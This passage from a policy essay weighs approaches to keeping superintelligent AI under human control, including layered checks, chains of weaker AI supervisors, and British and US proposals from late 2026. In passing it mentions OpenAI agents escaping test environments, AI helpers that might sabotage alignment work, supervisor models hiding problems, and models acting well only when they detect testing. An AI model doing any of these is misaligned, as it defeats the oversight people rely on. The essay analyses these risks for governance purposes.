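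Having several defences helps less if they share a weakness. Rost argues that if a superintelligence had a role in government, checks that normally work independently would start to fail together, because they all depend on people's ability to understand what the system is doing. Physical keys and fixed spending limits depend on that ability less than audits do.

This policy would look hopeless for a superintelligence if agents only slightly more capable than their designers kept escaping from well-designed restrictions. The OpenAI agents that broke out of their test environments are a warning, though better environments might have held them. The policy also works only if people apply the restrictions. Companies already sell personal agents that can spend money through their users' accounts, and the AI Futures Project expects the least cautious users to determine how quickly AI spreads.

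### Let each generation supervise the next

The leading laboratories are still building more capable systems and plan to use them to help make later ones safe. Scher and colleagues note that automating alignment research was the goal of an OpenAI team, since disbanded, and is a major focus of a team at Anthropic. In 1965, I. J. Good hoped that the first superhuman machine would explain how to control it. The laboratories plan instead to get help from a series of weaker systems before they build a superhuman one.

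This would be a chain of supervisors like the one Engels and colleagues modelled, so nobody would have to outwit a superintelligence directly. But the supervisors have to be honest, and each step in the chain has to be small enough for one supervisor to oversee the next.

Scher and colleagues argue that an early AI system may not be clever enough to help solve the problem, and that by the time one is, it may be too dangerous to use. People would also need either a system whose goal was for the work to succeed, or a way to get good work from one with other goals. Scher and colleagues consider both unlikely and think it would be irresponsible to gamble on them.

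One reply is that the first helpers don't have to solve the whole problem. The AI Futures Project, despite its doubts about control, thinks even a mediocre control system could give people time to find something better. The Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows that people can safely use work they could not have checked by hand. But alignment research has no equivalent of Lean's proof checker, so a helper's mistake or deliberate sabotage might look like progress.

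Supporters can add that a laboratory that stopped would only let a less careful one take the lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They see this as a reason for a treaty, but until there is one, a company may see it as a reason to continue.

Developers can test this policy as they go by planting faults in a new model's work and measuring how many the previous generation catches. If that share kept falling, or if the supervisors began hiding problems in the systems they watched, the plan would be failing. Engels and colleagues found low success rates when the overseer was much weaker, but the models they tested were older and were only playing roles. A sudden jump in ability would also be a serious problem, because no system nearly as capable would be available to supervise the new one. These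 tests protect people only if the company stops when the results are bad.

### What governments were proposing in late 2026

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) reports his warning that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, a December report in Business Quarter, says Burnham wants international principles to come before a British AI bill.

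Supporters of all four policies could accept that principle, because it leaves open whether control is possible. If control is possible, the principle is a guide to what developers should build into their systems. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, it rules out building a superintelligence with current methods. The compact's planned measures suggest that Britain expects oversight to work, at least for the systems it has in mind.

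*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three major proposals that members of the US Congress had put forward by 4 December. None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would do this without binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This assumes that evaluators can recognise a dangerous model, even one that behaves well because it detects that it is being tested. A rule about release also does little about systems that cause trouble inside the laboratory, as OpenAI's agents did. Kapoor and Narayanan would probably call the measure "extraordinary", because it restricts companies before any harm has happened and for what other people might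 do with their products. But Congress would have to pass it through the normal democratic process, which would meet another of their concerns.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, goes further. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to watch systems before release. Like Aguirre's plan, it uses liability, making developers responsible for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Such a limit makes most sense if people can learn to control more capable systems but need time. If nobody could ever control a superintelligence, slower growth would only postpone the loss of control, unless the government eventually set the limit to zero.

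Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. Scher and colleagues think that once AI can do AI research by itself, it might produce far more capable systems within months or a few years.
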